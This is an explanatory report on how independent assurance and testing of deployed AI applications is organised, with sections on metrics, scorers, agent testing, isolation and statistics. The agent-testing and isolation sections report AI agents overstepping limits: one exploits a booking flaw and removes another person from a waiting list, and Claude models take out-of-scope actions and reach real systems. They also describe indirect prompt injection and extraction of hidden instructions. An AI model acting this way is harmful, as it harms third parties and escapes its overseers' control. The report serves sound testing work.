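# How independent assurance of deployed AI systems is organised and tested

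## What is AI assurance, and who provides it?

AI assurance is the work of measuring how far people can trust an artificial intelligence system and telling others the result. The people who want to know often did not build the system. They include a hospital buying a tool that summarises scan reports, a bank about to offer its customers a chatbot, a regulator, and a job applicant whose CV a program has sorted. Few of them can examine the system themselves, so they depend on other people's tests, inspections and certificates, much as a lender depends on an accountant's opinion of a borrower's books.

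The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Communication separates assurance from ordinary quality control, since a developer who tests a product but does not share the results has given nobody else a reason to trust it. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition, in which an assurer asks whether a system does everything its supplier promises and nothing it should not, whether it fits the values of the organisation using it, and whether it is lawful and suitable in the particular setting. An assurer cannot answer the last two questions by studying the software alone, because the answers depend on who is using it and for what.

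### The terms, applied to one hospital

Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions before a procedure, such as when to stop eating, whether to keep taking a blood thinner, and where to park. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. The hospital rents the model from a technology company. A contractor has connected the model to the hospital's leaflets and appointment system, written the instructions that go to the model with every question, and added a filter that passes emergencies to a nurse. The model and these additions together make up the *application*. The hospital is the *deployer* because it puts the application to use.

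*Technical testing* means running the application on chosen inputs and scoring what it does. A tester might ask the chatbot 500 questions, compare the replies with answers agreed on by the hospital's pharmacists and nurses, and report that 23 replies were wrong, including four that were dangerous. This gives the hospital an error rate for those questions on that day.

An *audit* is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in findings. The chatbot's auditor would ask who approved it, who keeps the leaflets up to date, whether anyone reads the complaints, and what the contractor did the last time the technology company changed the underlying model. She might well read the tester's results or order new tests, but her findings concern whether the hospital and its contractor built and ran the chatbot as the criteria require.

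*Certification* is a written statement by an outside body that a product, process, organisation or person meets a stated standard. A reader of the certificate needs to know which of these it covers. If the contractor holds a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, the certifier has vouched for how the contractor manages its AI work in general, but not for the chatbot's advice on blood thinners.

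In *accreditation*, an accreditor checks the assurance firm rather than the chatbot. DSIT describes it as the assessment of organisations to confirm that they can certify, test or inspect competently, impartially and consistently. In the UK, this is done by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Testing, inspection and certification are together called *conformity assessment*, which covers any procedure for showing that specified requirements are met. The term comes from product standards, and ISO, the international standards body, maintains its official vocabulary (ISO, 2020).

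### Where authors disagree about the words

Not everyone distinguishes audit from assurance in the same way. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an assurance framework, borrows its distinction from business accounting, where an audit checks that a company's statements and records are accurate, while assurance also examines the processes that produced the records. The paper draws three contrasts for AI. Audits look at a system's outcomes, while assurance looks at both outcomes and process. Audits mostly happen after deployment, while assurance continues throughout the system's life. Audits are also more punitive and look for failures to comply, while assurance involves working with the people responsible to improve the system.

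Kim and colleagues also treat an audit as one (major) element of assurance, so their usage differs from the British one mainly in how much the word "audit" covers. Under their definition, the hospital auditor's questions about leaflets and complaints fall outside auditing. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for examinations of process too, and some distinguish "process audits" from "technology-oriented audits".

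This report uses "assurance" in the British government's broad sense, which covers testing, audit and certification. "Audit" here includes examinations of an organisation's processes as well as of a system's results, mainly because certifiers of management systems already call their inspections audits, and a narrower definition would require a new name for that work.

Buyers are less sure of the vocabulary than researchers. For DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the consultancy DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Nearly all knew of risk assessments (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%), conformity assessments (61%) and red-teaming (35%), which means deliberately probing a system for failures. Interviews with senior leaders showed that terms also vary by sector, with financial firms preferring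 "risk management" and recruiters "ethical AI". DSIT also cites research by UK regulators in which larger providers tended to offer an audit of the full lifecycle with tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tended to offer a more hands-off audit of governance. A hospital comparing two quotes for "an AI audit" could therefore be looking at quite different services.

### Why a safe model is not enough

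Companies that develop large language models publish test results for them, such as how often a model refuses to help with something dangerous or how it scores on medical exam questions. Good results on these tests are not, on their own, assurance of a hospital chatbot built on the model. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, has tried to shift attention from the model to the finished application. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, its report on a pilot that paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms, calls work on model safety and capability "necessary, but not sufficient", and gives two reasons.

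Whether an AI application is acceptable depends on its context, including its use, the organisation and industry it operates in, and the expectations of the people there. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "hallucination", where a language model fluently states something false. Very little hallucination may be acceptable in a health care application, but rather more may be acceptable in an internal helpdesk for employees. The same model with the same error rate could therefore be acceptable in one setting and not the other, and a buyer cannot determine which from any test of the model.

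The other is complexity. A working application combines the model with existing data sources, processes and systems, and each of these can fail while the model performs perfectly well. The hospital's chatbot might fetch last year's leaflet, or read the wrong patient's appointment, or hold back a good answer because the filter mistook it for an emergency. Some invented figures show how this adds up. Say the chatbot finds the right leaflet for 95% of questions, the model reads the leaflet correctly 98% of the time, and the filter lets a correct answer through 99% of the time. If these failures are independent of one another, the patient gets a correct answer for

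0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.92

or about 92% of questions. The model's own error rate is 2%, and the application's is about 8%.

An application can also be safer than the model inside it, because a well-designed filter may catch dangerous replies that the model would have given on its own. Model results are still useful, since any application built on a model that cannot read a leaflet will fail. But the hospital cannot determine from those results alone whether its application is safer or less safe than the model.

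### First, second and third parties

It matters who tests a chatbot, and conformity assessment has standard names for the three possibilities. In a *first-party* assessment, the supplier checks its own product, as when the contractor tests the chatbot before handing it over. In a *second-party* assessment, the checker has an interest in the product as a customer or user, as when the hospital runs its own trial before paying. In a *third-party* assessment, the checker is independent of the supplier and has no customer or user interest in the product.

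These categories were developed for goods that one firm makes and another buys, and they fit AI applications a little awkwardly. The hospital is its contractor's customer, but to a patient it is the supplier, and its trial looks like a supplier checking its own product. A third-party assurer, as the term is used here, must therefore be independent of both developer and deployer. The AI Verify Foundation likewise required the testing organisation in its pilot to be different from the one that had built or deployed the application. Kim and colleagues define a third party more loosely, as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so on a literal reading the hospital's internal audit department might qualify.

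The main advantage of an outside assurer is that it has no stake in the result. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, DSIT found that participants cared as much about who carried out assurance as about how it was done. They thought that assurance delivered only by a profit-motivated developer would not be trustworthy, and one asked for "a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff". The sample is too small to show how common this view is, but the reasoning is hard to fault. DSIT also argues that developers may lack the legal, ethical and sociological knowledge that good assurance needs. They may also have a different appetite for risk from the system's users, and so spend the wrong amount on checking it.

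An outside assurer lacks access to information it may need. DSIT's list of this information includes the limits of what the system is meant to do, its training data and outputs, the underlying algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and updating it, and the documents that describe how its owners govern it. Not every service needs all of this. A tester could learn a lot about the hospital's chatbot through the public website, while an auditor would need the complaints log and the contracts. Firms' reasons for not sharing information include commercial secrecy and worry about exposing more than the assurer needs, and sometimes nobody kept the records. If the hospital rents its model, it may be willing to share the model's inner workings but not have them.

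There is a trade-off between inside and outside assurance, which Kim and colleagues note for audits in particular. Insiders have the information but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have neither. Which an organisation chooses seems to depend largely on its own skills. Karner and colleagues interviewed government officials and industry providers in British defence, policing and national security, and found that bodies with strong technical staff mostly test in-house, while those without hire others to do most of it. One intelligence organisation runs its own reviews and audits and uses outside tools only for some specialist tasks. The police outsourced accuracy and bias testing of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which subcontracted a private company. The organisations most dependent on outside assurers are therefore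 probably also the least able to judge the quality of what they buy.

### The size of the British market

Some assurers work without charging a fee. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, counts independent researchers from universities and civil society as assurers. Frontier Economics, a consultancy commissioned by DSIT, estimated the size of the commercial market in the UK. Its estimate, published by DSIT in November 2024, is that 524 companies supply AI assurance goods and services in the UK, employ about 12,500 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024 (the value of what they produce, minus the goods and services used to produce it). Relative to the size of the economy, the UK market is bigger than those in the United States, Germany and France.

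These figures cover more than independent assurance. Of the 524 companies, 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other things, 33 are companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house, and only 84 are specialists whose core business is assurance. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion. Specialists and developers together employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves roughly 500 people across the other 215 companies, or two to three each. DSIT concedes that third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of the market.

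The 2025 roadmap also gives a much lower estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", which it credits to the same 2024 research. The figures most likely differ because the 524 are companies that supply the UK market, which can include foreign firms, while the 161 are all based in the UK. DSIT does not break down the 161, but the 84 specialists are all UK-based, so they presumably make up about half of it, and developers and diversified firms most of the rest.

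The forecasts need similar care because they rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* put the market at £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even with many of today's obstacles still in place. Ten months later, DSIT put it at £18.8 billion for the same year, provided the barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed. DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), the accompanying statement to Parliament, presents this figure as an upper limit, saying the market "could be worth as much as" that. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the lower forecast implies growth of about 18% a year for eleven years, and the higher one about 30%. The condition attached to the higher forecast concerns how much AI British organisations adopt, not whether they will choose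 to have outsiders check it.

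## How does an outside firm test a deployed AI application?

An organisation that hires an outside firm to test an AI application has to agree with it on which risks matter, how to measure each one, what inputs to give the application, and who or what will score the outputs. The AI Verify Foundation set out these four choices after its pilot in Singapore. The choices constrain one another. For example, measuring accuracy requires inputs with known answers, and a test that produces ten thousand replies has too many for a doctor to score.

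*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers the same topics in more detail for applications built on large language models (LLMs). IMDA wrote it mainly for testing before launch. Testing an application already in use is much the same, except that the tester may have real questions and complaints to work from.

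### Which risks matter

In the pilot, the deployers chose which risks to test. Changi General Hospital, whose application summarises reports on bowel examinations, was concerned about wrong facts and wrong advice on follow-up. MIND Interview, which screens job candidates, was concerned about unfair bias. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, was concerned about replies that offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities there. Checkmate, which tells people whether a message is a scam, had to consider scammers trying to trick its service into calling a fraudulent message genuine.

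IMDA describes two ways to draw up such a list. A deployer can start from a comprehensive risk framework and rate every item for its intended use, which gives more confidence when the stakes are high. Or it can start from what would hurt the organisation and the people affected, which is faster, but it may have to justify its decisions later. The kit covers five risks: inaccuracy (including hallucination), bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and adversarial prompts, which are messages written to override an application's safeguards.

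IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot that only staff use, where leaks and adversarial prompts may be lesser concerns. The hospital chatbot described earlier is on a public website and can read the appointment system, so both risks belong near the top of its list. IMDA's other factors include whether the users are vulnerable and whether staff have time to review the outputs. A less obvious factor is fine-tuning (further training of the model on specialised data), which can weaken safeguards that the model's developer put in.

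To fit the schedule, the pilot's testers tested only some of the risks that deployers had named. Readers of a test report therefore need to know which risks the client and the tester left out, since a good accuracy score does not show whether an application leaks information.

### Which metric, and what counts as a pass

Testers use metrics to measure the risks an application poses. Changi Airport wanted to know whether its virtual assistant was turning away legitimate questions, so the tester measured the share of refused requests that the assistant should have answered. MIND Interview's tester used impact ratios, which compare selection rates between groups. Standard Chartered, a bank, had two concerns about its application, which drafts emails to wealthy clients. The tester measured the rate of invented or contradictory statements, and also how much drafts written from identical inputs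 varied. For the variation, the tester used cosine similarity, which compares two texts by converting them into lists of numbers and measuring how nearly the lists point in the same direction.

Accuracy is harder to measure than it sounds. If the application answers A, B or C, a tester can count exact matches with the answer key. For a sentence, the tester could count shared words, but then "couch" is wrong where the key has "sofa". Metrics that compare meanings avoid this at the price of being more expensive and harder to interpret. For long answers, IMDA suggests breaking the text into separate claims and calculating two figures:

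precision = accurate claims in the output ÷ all claims in the output

completeness = accurate claims in the output ÷ all claims in the expected answer

Suppose a patient asks the hospital chatbot how to prepare for a procedure. The agreed answer contains five facts. The chatbot makes four claims, three of which are right. Its precision is 3/4, or 75%, and its completeness is 3/5, or 60%. IMDA says that a deployer of a question-answering application might put precision first, because users can always ask a follow-up question. That seems wrong for this chatbot, because a patient who doesn't know that blood thinners matter will not ask about them.

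Sometimes there is no agreed answer, and the tester can check only *grounding*, meaning whether the source documents support each claim. A grounded reply can still be false if its source is out of date, such as a hospital leaflet from last year. An output can also score well without being useful. IMDA points out that a summary that copies its source word for word would get full marks for grounding and completeness, so a tester may need to measure length as well.

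The client also needs a pass mark, which IMDA recommends setting before the test so that nobody moves it after seeing the results. The application can be compared with the person who used to do the job, a competing product, its own previous version or the underlying model. Litmus, a testing service that Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech) runs for other agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so a chatbot tested on all of them could give 80 unsafe replies and still pass. GovTech accepts some failures because most users are not determined attackers, but it considers that certain failures, such as harmful specialised advice, need investigation even if they happen once.

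IMDA allows a deployer to lower the pass mark after testing with proper justification, for instance because a person now checks the outputs. This is reasonable, but a client with a disappointing result has an incentive to lower the mark too. An outside tester can at least report both the original and revised marks.

### Which inputs to use

A *benchmark* is a standard set of prompts with answers or marking criteria. The pilot's testers used benchmarks for risks that look similar from one application to the next, such as toxic content or poor security. Parasoft, for example, used its standard security and compliance requirements to check code rewritten by an assistant that the technology company NCS had built. Benchmarks save testers from writing new questions and let a buyer compare products. But no public benchmark contains the hospital's leaflets, and content standards vary by place. In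 January 2026, IMDA could recommend a finished benchmark for content that is harmful or illegal in a Western context, but the equivalents for Singapore and South-East Asia were still in development. A fixed list of single prompts is also a poor guide to how an application behaves twenty messages into a conversation.

Most testers in the pilot relied on *cases specific to the use*. The best cases come from past records, such as a hospital's old reports and the conclusions its doctors drew from them. Most deployers had few such records, and some testers made synthetic cases instead. Verify AI had an LLM write questions from the document behind a road-safety chatbot. This is convenient because the tester already has the answer to each question and the passage that contains it. But if a second document also contains the answer, the tester may wrongly mark the application down for using it. Questions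 written from a document also tend to use its vocabulary, while real users, such as patients, may word their questions differently.

Historical cases have a different weakness, which is that the past decisions may have been unfair. A hiring tool scored against past hiring decisions will do well if it reproduces an unfair recruiter's choices. IMDA notes that bias tests in general compare outputs with reference outcomes, and that someone still has to judge whether those outcomes were fair.

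*Simulated edge cases* test how an application handles rare, damaged or strange inputs. Tookitaki sells an assistant that writes up money-laundering alerts for bank investigators. Its tester, Resaro, used 200 English samples, 100 Mandarin samples and 100 samples with realistic errors added, such as missing values and inconsistent figures. Similarly, a tester can check for bias by changing only the applicant's sex or race in a CV. GovTech's free tool KnowOrNot removes one piece of information at a time from a model's source material and then asks the model about it, so the correct response is "I don't know". Because the tester decides how common each oddity is, the failure rate in these tests does not show how often the application will fail in use.

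In *red-teaming*, the tester adapts to what the application does. PRISM Eval tested the Changi Airport assistant with an automated tool that wrote a prompt, had an LLM score how unsafe or misleading the reply was, then refined the prompt and tried again. Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal knowledge bot reveal confidential designs or its own hidden instructions, since employees can be attackers too. Red-teaming suits long conversations and failures that no one has listed in advance.

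The testers' languages and cultural knowledge affect which failures they find. In 2026, IMDA ran a red-teaming challenge on data leakage in several languages, in which one query was "Do you know any special words?" IMDA (2026) suggests that in languages with less training data, a model may fail to recognise that "special words", "secret phrase" and "protected information" mean the same thing, which would make its safeguards easier to get around. A team that spoke only English would not have found this. In an earlier challenge, experts from nine Asian countries found that models produced cultural stereotypes in response to everyday prompts as well as hostile ones.

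A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the application is secure, because a cleverer attacker might have got through. The success rate also depends on how hard the tester tried. Comparing products red-teamed by different firms is therefore risky, and a buyer who wants a comparison would do better with a benchmark.

### Who or what scores the outputs

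LLM judges were the most common scorers in the pilot, used in 14 of the 17 cases. Human reviewers were used in 13, fixed rules in 10 and smaller models in 4. On average, a test combined two or three kinds of scorer.

Expert judgment is the usual standard of quality, and there may be no substitute for it on questions such as whether a reply to a worried patient is safe. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another on subjective matters. Testers in the pilot mostly used human reviewers for small, custom tests and for checking automated scores.

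Some checks can use fixed rules. A short program can check whether a date matches, or whether the chatbot gave the exact fallback message required for off-topic questions. The program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result each time. But a rule that looks for banned words will miss a misspelt insult or a polite paraphrase of one, and a rule that doesn't account for an unusual case will get that case wrong every time.

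Small models can catch some problems that rules miss. A firm might train one to recognise toxic text, or claims that a source does not support, and run it cheaply over very many outputs. Such a model tends to be more consistent than a general LLM, but someone must first collect training examples, and it may not work for other tasks. Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's free testing toolkit, uses a small model, LlamaGuard-2-8B, with one safety benchmark because that model missed fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives considered.

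LLM judges are probably popular because a tester can set one up for a new question within minutes, using only written instructions. But they can favour longer answers, give different verdicts from one run to the next, or make the same mistakes as the application they are judging. IMDA advises using them to supplement experts rather than replace them, and having experts score a sample to check that the judge is working as intended. How much testers can conclude from a score depends on how large the judge's errors are and how many cases it takes to detect them.

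Different scoring methods can also catch different faults in the same output. IMDA and the Singapore Academy of Law tested GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises Singaporean court judgments. They checked legal phrasing by measuring word overlap, and facts by comparing the summary with the judgment sentence by sentence. Human readers then looked for subtler mistakes. In response, the developers made the tool highlight paragraphs with weak support in the judgment so that lawyers know which ones to check.

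### A worked case: the colonoscopy summariser

Changi General Hospital's application reads free-text reports from a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) and from the laboratory that examined the tissue. It picks out facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should return for another examination. The recommendation is supposed to follow guidelines from the US Multi-Society Task Force. The model is a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude, which the hospital accesses through a government platform called PAIR.

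The hospital wanted to use the summaries at scale without having a person check each one. It had already tried a popular open-source metric for scoring summaries automatically, but was unsure whether the scores reflected what a clinician would think. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* describes how SoftServe, a digital consultancy, built a more detailed test:

1. Hospital staff and clinical experts prepared an answer key for about 100 anonymised past reports, with eight facts and a recommendation for each.
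2. The hospital altered its prompt slightly, so that the application returned the eight facts as labelled fields and a script could read them.
3. SoftServe wrote the guidelines as rules in the programming language Python, so that a program could take a set of facts and work out the recommendation.
4. Scripts compared the application's facts with the key, and its recommendation with the key. They also checked whether the recommendation followed from the application's own facts, and whether those facts contradicted one another (a report with no adenomas, a kind of polyp, cannot have a largest adenoma).

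SoftServe did not need an LLM judge. Once the output consisted of labelled fields, fixed rules could do the scoring.

The work took the two teams about 30 hours, and running the model cost very little. The 30 hours probably exclude much of the clinicians' labelling, because eight facts and a recommendation for each of 100 reports make 900 entries, which at two minutes each would take all 30 hours and leave no time for writing code. A hospital without an existing answer key would probably need more time.

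The accuracy scores are confidential, but SoftServe said that the application sometimes made the correct recommendation despite getting a fact wrong. This is probably because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so an error in one need not change the outcome.

An application can misread a measurement and still make the right recommendation. Under a simplified rule, a patient should return in three years if the largest polyp measures at least 10 mm or if there are five or more polyps, and otherwise in seven years. One patient has six polyps, the largest 12 mm. The application misreads 12 mm as 2 mm but counts the polyps correctly, so it still correctly recommends three years. Another patient has two polyps, the largest also 12 mm. Here the same misreading leads the application to recommend seven years, four years later than the patient should return.

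Suppose the test includes 50 patients with a large polyp and the application misreads the size for 10 of them. If eight of those ten have five or more polyps, a test of recommendations alone will show two errors, while a test of the facts will show ten. The two-error result would understate how often the application will give wrong recommendations at a hospital where most patients have one or two polyps.

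Comparing the results of the checks also helps to find the cause:

| Facts match the experts' | Recommendation matches the experts' | Recommendation follows from the application's own facts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | A misread fact that made no difference for this patient |
| No | No | Yes | A misread fact that changed the advice |
| Yes | No | No | The model misapplied the guidelines |
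| No | Yes | No | Two errors cancelled out, or the model took its advice straight from the report |
| Yes | Yes | No | A gap in the coded rules |

The last row shows a fault in the test rather than the application. SoftServe found edge cases that its Python rules had missed, so the Foundation concluded that an expert has to stay involved. It also said the hospital might have fitted its prompt too closely to particular examples, which would need further investigation.

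The Foundation says extracting one fact at a time appeared significantly more accurate than asking for all eight at once. This result deserves less weight because, as the Foundation describes the comparison, the facts extracted one at a time were those in the answer key, which is correct by definition.

The test also led to ideas for changing the design. If the model only extracted facts and the coded rules produced the recommendation, the model could no longer misapply the guidelines. PAIR could not run such code by itself, so this change would have required either substantial integration work or extra steps for the clinicians. Easier changes include showing the sentence each fact came from and sending cases to a person when the application has low confidence in a fact.

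### Testing the parts

IMDA distinguishes *output testing*, which checks an application's final result, from *component testing*, which checks the steps inside it. It recommends component testing when outputs are poor, to find the fault, and also when they look fine, because a correct answer can hide a fault. For example, a hospital's chatbot might retrieve an irrelevant document but still answer correctly from what the model learned in training. If the hospital then changed its policy, the chatbot would keep giving the old answer.

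A chatbot that looks things up has two main parts, one that searches for passages and one that writes the reply. IMDA compares this to an open-book exam, in which a student can fail by opening the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one. To test the search, the tester lists the passages it should find for each question and counts how many it found. IMDA suggests prioritising missing passages over irrelevant ones, since models are fairly good at ignoring material they do not need. To test the writing, the tester checks each claim in the reply against the passages the search returned.

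Another method is to switch a part off and repeat the test. If the hospital chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of replies with its filter and 10% without it, the filter prevents most of the dangerous replies, and the hospital should be careful about changing it. An outside firm can do this test only if the deployer gives it access to the parts.

### How testing an agent differs

An agent is an AI application that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a search function, an email account or a booking system. The steps matter more here than in the colonoscopy case because they can do harm themselves. An agent might cancel a stranger's appointment on the way to a correct result, whereas an extraction error hurts someone only if it affects a recommendation.

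IMDA said in its January kit that agents would need different methods, and in October 2026 it launched a second kit, the *Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability*. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists unauthorised access to sensitive information and unintended actions as the risks that prompted the new kit. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, as well as government agencies. Testers using the kit check both whether the agent reached the right outcome and how it got there, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026).

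Suppose the hospital upgrades its chatbot so that it can move appointments. In a copy of the appointment system, a tester asks it to find an earlier date for a fictional patient, and it does. An output test would stop there. With the new kit's approach, the tester also goes through the log of everything the agent did, and asks:

- **Tools.** Did it use the ordinary booking function, or one meant for staff?
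- **Data.** Did it open only this patient's record, or search through other people's?
- **Permissions.** Did it take a free slot, or make one by moving someone else?
- **Safeguards.** If the change needed a nurse's approval, did the request reach the nurse, and did the agent wait?

Chee describes a real incident much like this. Someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got into the class could have given the agent full marks.

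Fixed rules can score much of this, since a program can compare the log with a list of permitted tools and records. There are often several acceptable ways to move an appointment, so a tester who insists on one exact sequence will fail agents that did nothing wrong. The answer key should instead specify the result, the steps that must happen (the nurse's approval) and the actions that must not. An expert or an LLM judge still has to assess whether the decisions along the way were sensible.

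Some tests have to trigger the safeguards deliberately, because an ordinary task may never do so. A tester can put an instruction inside a document that the agent will read, such as a patient's letter with a hidden line telling the agent to send the whole appointment list to an outside address. This attack is called an *indirect prompt injection*, and the January kit already covers it for other LLM applications. If the agent tries to send the list and a filter blocks it, the tester should report both that the filter worked and that the agent tried to follow the hidden instruction.

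Agents also take different routes on different runs, so a single clean run is weak evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. A tester who checked one of the 43 runs at random would have had about a four in five chance of seeing none of these actions.

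Outside firms have started to test AI applications for ordinary businesses. AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI Assurance Work In The Real World* (2026) mentions that Knovel Engineering evaluated AI agents for a real-estate use at the company CDL, as part of Singapore's testing sandbox.

### Isolating the test

Testers must isolate agents from real systems because an agent with a live connection can do real damage during the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

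Telling the agent that it is in a simulation does not isolate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had told the models they had no internet access but had connected them by mistake. In AISI's test the connection was deliberate. This was standard for its cyber tests at the time, but AISI has since changed the practice. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends rehearsing the emergency shutdown and giving agents few permissions and short-lived passwords that operators can quickly revoke. The guidance is for higher-risk tests of cyber abilities, but a firm testing a booking agent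 could follow most of it at little cost.

Isolation makes the test less realistic, which would have mattered in the gym booking case because the agent exploited a flaw in the booking system itself. A simplified imitation of that system would probably have omitted the flaw, leaving the agent no unauthorised route to take. The safest useful arrangement is therefore a disconnected copy of the deployer's actual system, with the same permissions but fictional records. An outside firm needs the deployer's help to build one.

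## How much does a test result prove, and for how long?

Suppose a tester asks the hospital chatbot 100 questions and finds 95 of the answers correct. A different 100 questions would probably have given a slightly different score, and the hospital cares about the true rate, meaning the share of correct answers across the thousands of questions its patients will ask. A *confidence interval* is a range for the true rate, calculated from the sample. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true rate.

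### How many cases a claim needs

The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. It does badly in small tests. If the chatbot answers all 100 questions correctly, the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the tester had proved it perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests for which they knew the true rate. At 100 cases, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

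(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

If a chatbot answers 95 of 100 test questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 89% to 98%, so the test has not quite shown that it is right at least 90% of the time. With 380 correct answers out of 400, the interval is 92% to 97%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases.

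Rare failures need much larger tests. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below r needs that chance to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r)

After 100 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, or 473 if one fails. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 without a failure. The colonoscopy test sampled about 100 reports, so it could not have ruled out a serious error in one report in fifty even if every summary had been perfect.

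The chatbot in the earlier example gave four dangerous replies in 500, a rate of 0.8%. The Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 2.0%. If patients ask 1,000 questions a week, that means three to twenty dangerous replies, and a hospital might well launch the chatbot at three and withdraw it at twenty.

### Why 100 replies may be fewer than 100 cases

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent of one another and representative of real use. Test sets often break both assumptions.

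Suppose half of the 100 questions concern medication and half concern parking, and the chatbot gets five wrong, all about medication. Its failure rate in the test is 5%. If only a fifth of patients' real questions concern medication, its failure rate in use is about 2%, and if four fifths do, it is about 8%. A tester can correct for this by weighting each topic by its share of real questions, but only if the hospital knows those shares.

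Independence fails when a tester counts each turn of a conversation as a separate case. If the chatbot opens the wrong appointment in its first reply, its next four replies will probably be wrong too. A rough correction for the effective number of cases is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between replies in the same conversation. With 100 replies from 20 conversations and a correlation of 0.5, the tester has the equivalent of 33 cases, and the interval around 95% widens to roughly 82% to 99%. If the replies in a conversation always succeed or fail together, there are only 20 cases. A test with no failures would then leave room for a failure rate of 14%, rather than 3%.

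The same problem arises with ten questions about one leaflet. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests, the usual statistical adjustment for such clusters still gives intervals that are too narrow, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters got them right. A simpler option is to count each conversation as one case and fail it if any reply fails. This requires more conversations, which the test probably should have included anyway.

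### Correcting for an LLM judge

So far the scores have been correct by assumption. When an LLM judge does the scoring, the failure rate it reports mixes the application's errors with its own. Two numbers describe a judge that looks for failures. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If q is the share of replies that the judge flags, then

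true failure rate = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. (They count correct answers rather than failures, which swaps the two terms.)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 10% of the chatbot's replies. The corrected failure rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7%. In 1,000 replies, there are about 67 real failures. The judge catches 53 of them and also flags 47 acceptable replies, so almost half of its flags are false alarms.

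With this judge, the raw figure is too high when the true failure rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. An application that never failed would still appear to fail 5% of the time, so the judge alone cannot be used to show that dangerous replies are rarer than one in a hundred.

To estimate the judge's two error rates, the tester has experts and the judge score the same replies separately, then counts how often the judge was right about the failures and about the acceptable replies. If the experts find 50 failures and the judge flags 40 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. If it passes 190 of 200 replies that the experts accepted, its specificity is 95%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones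 and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs.

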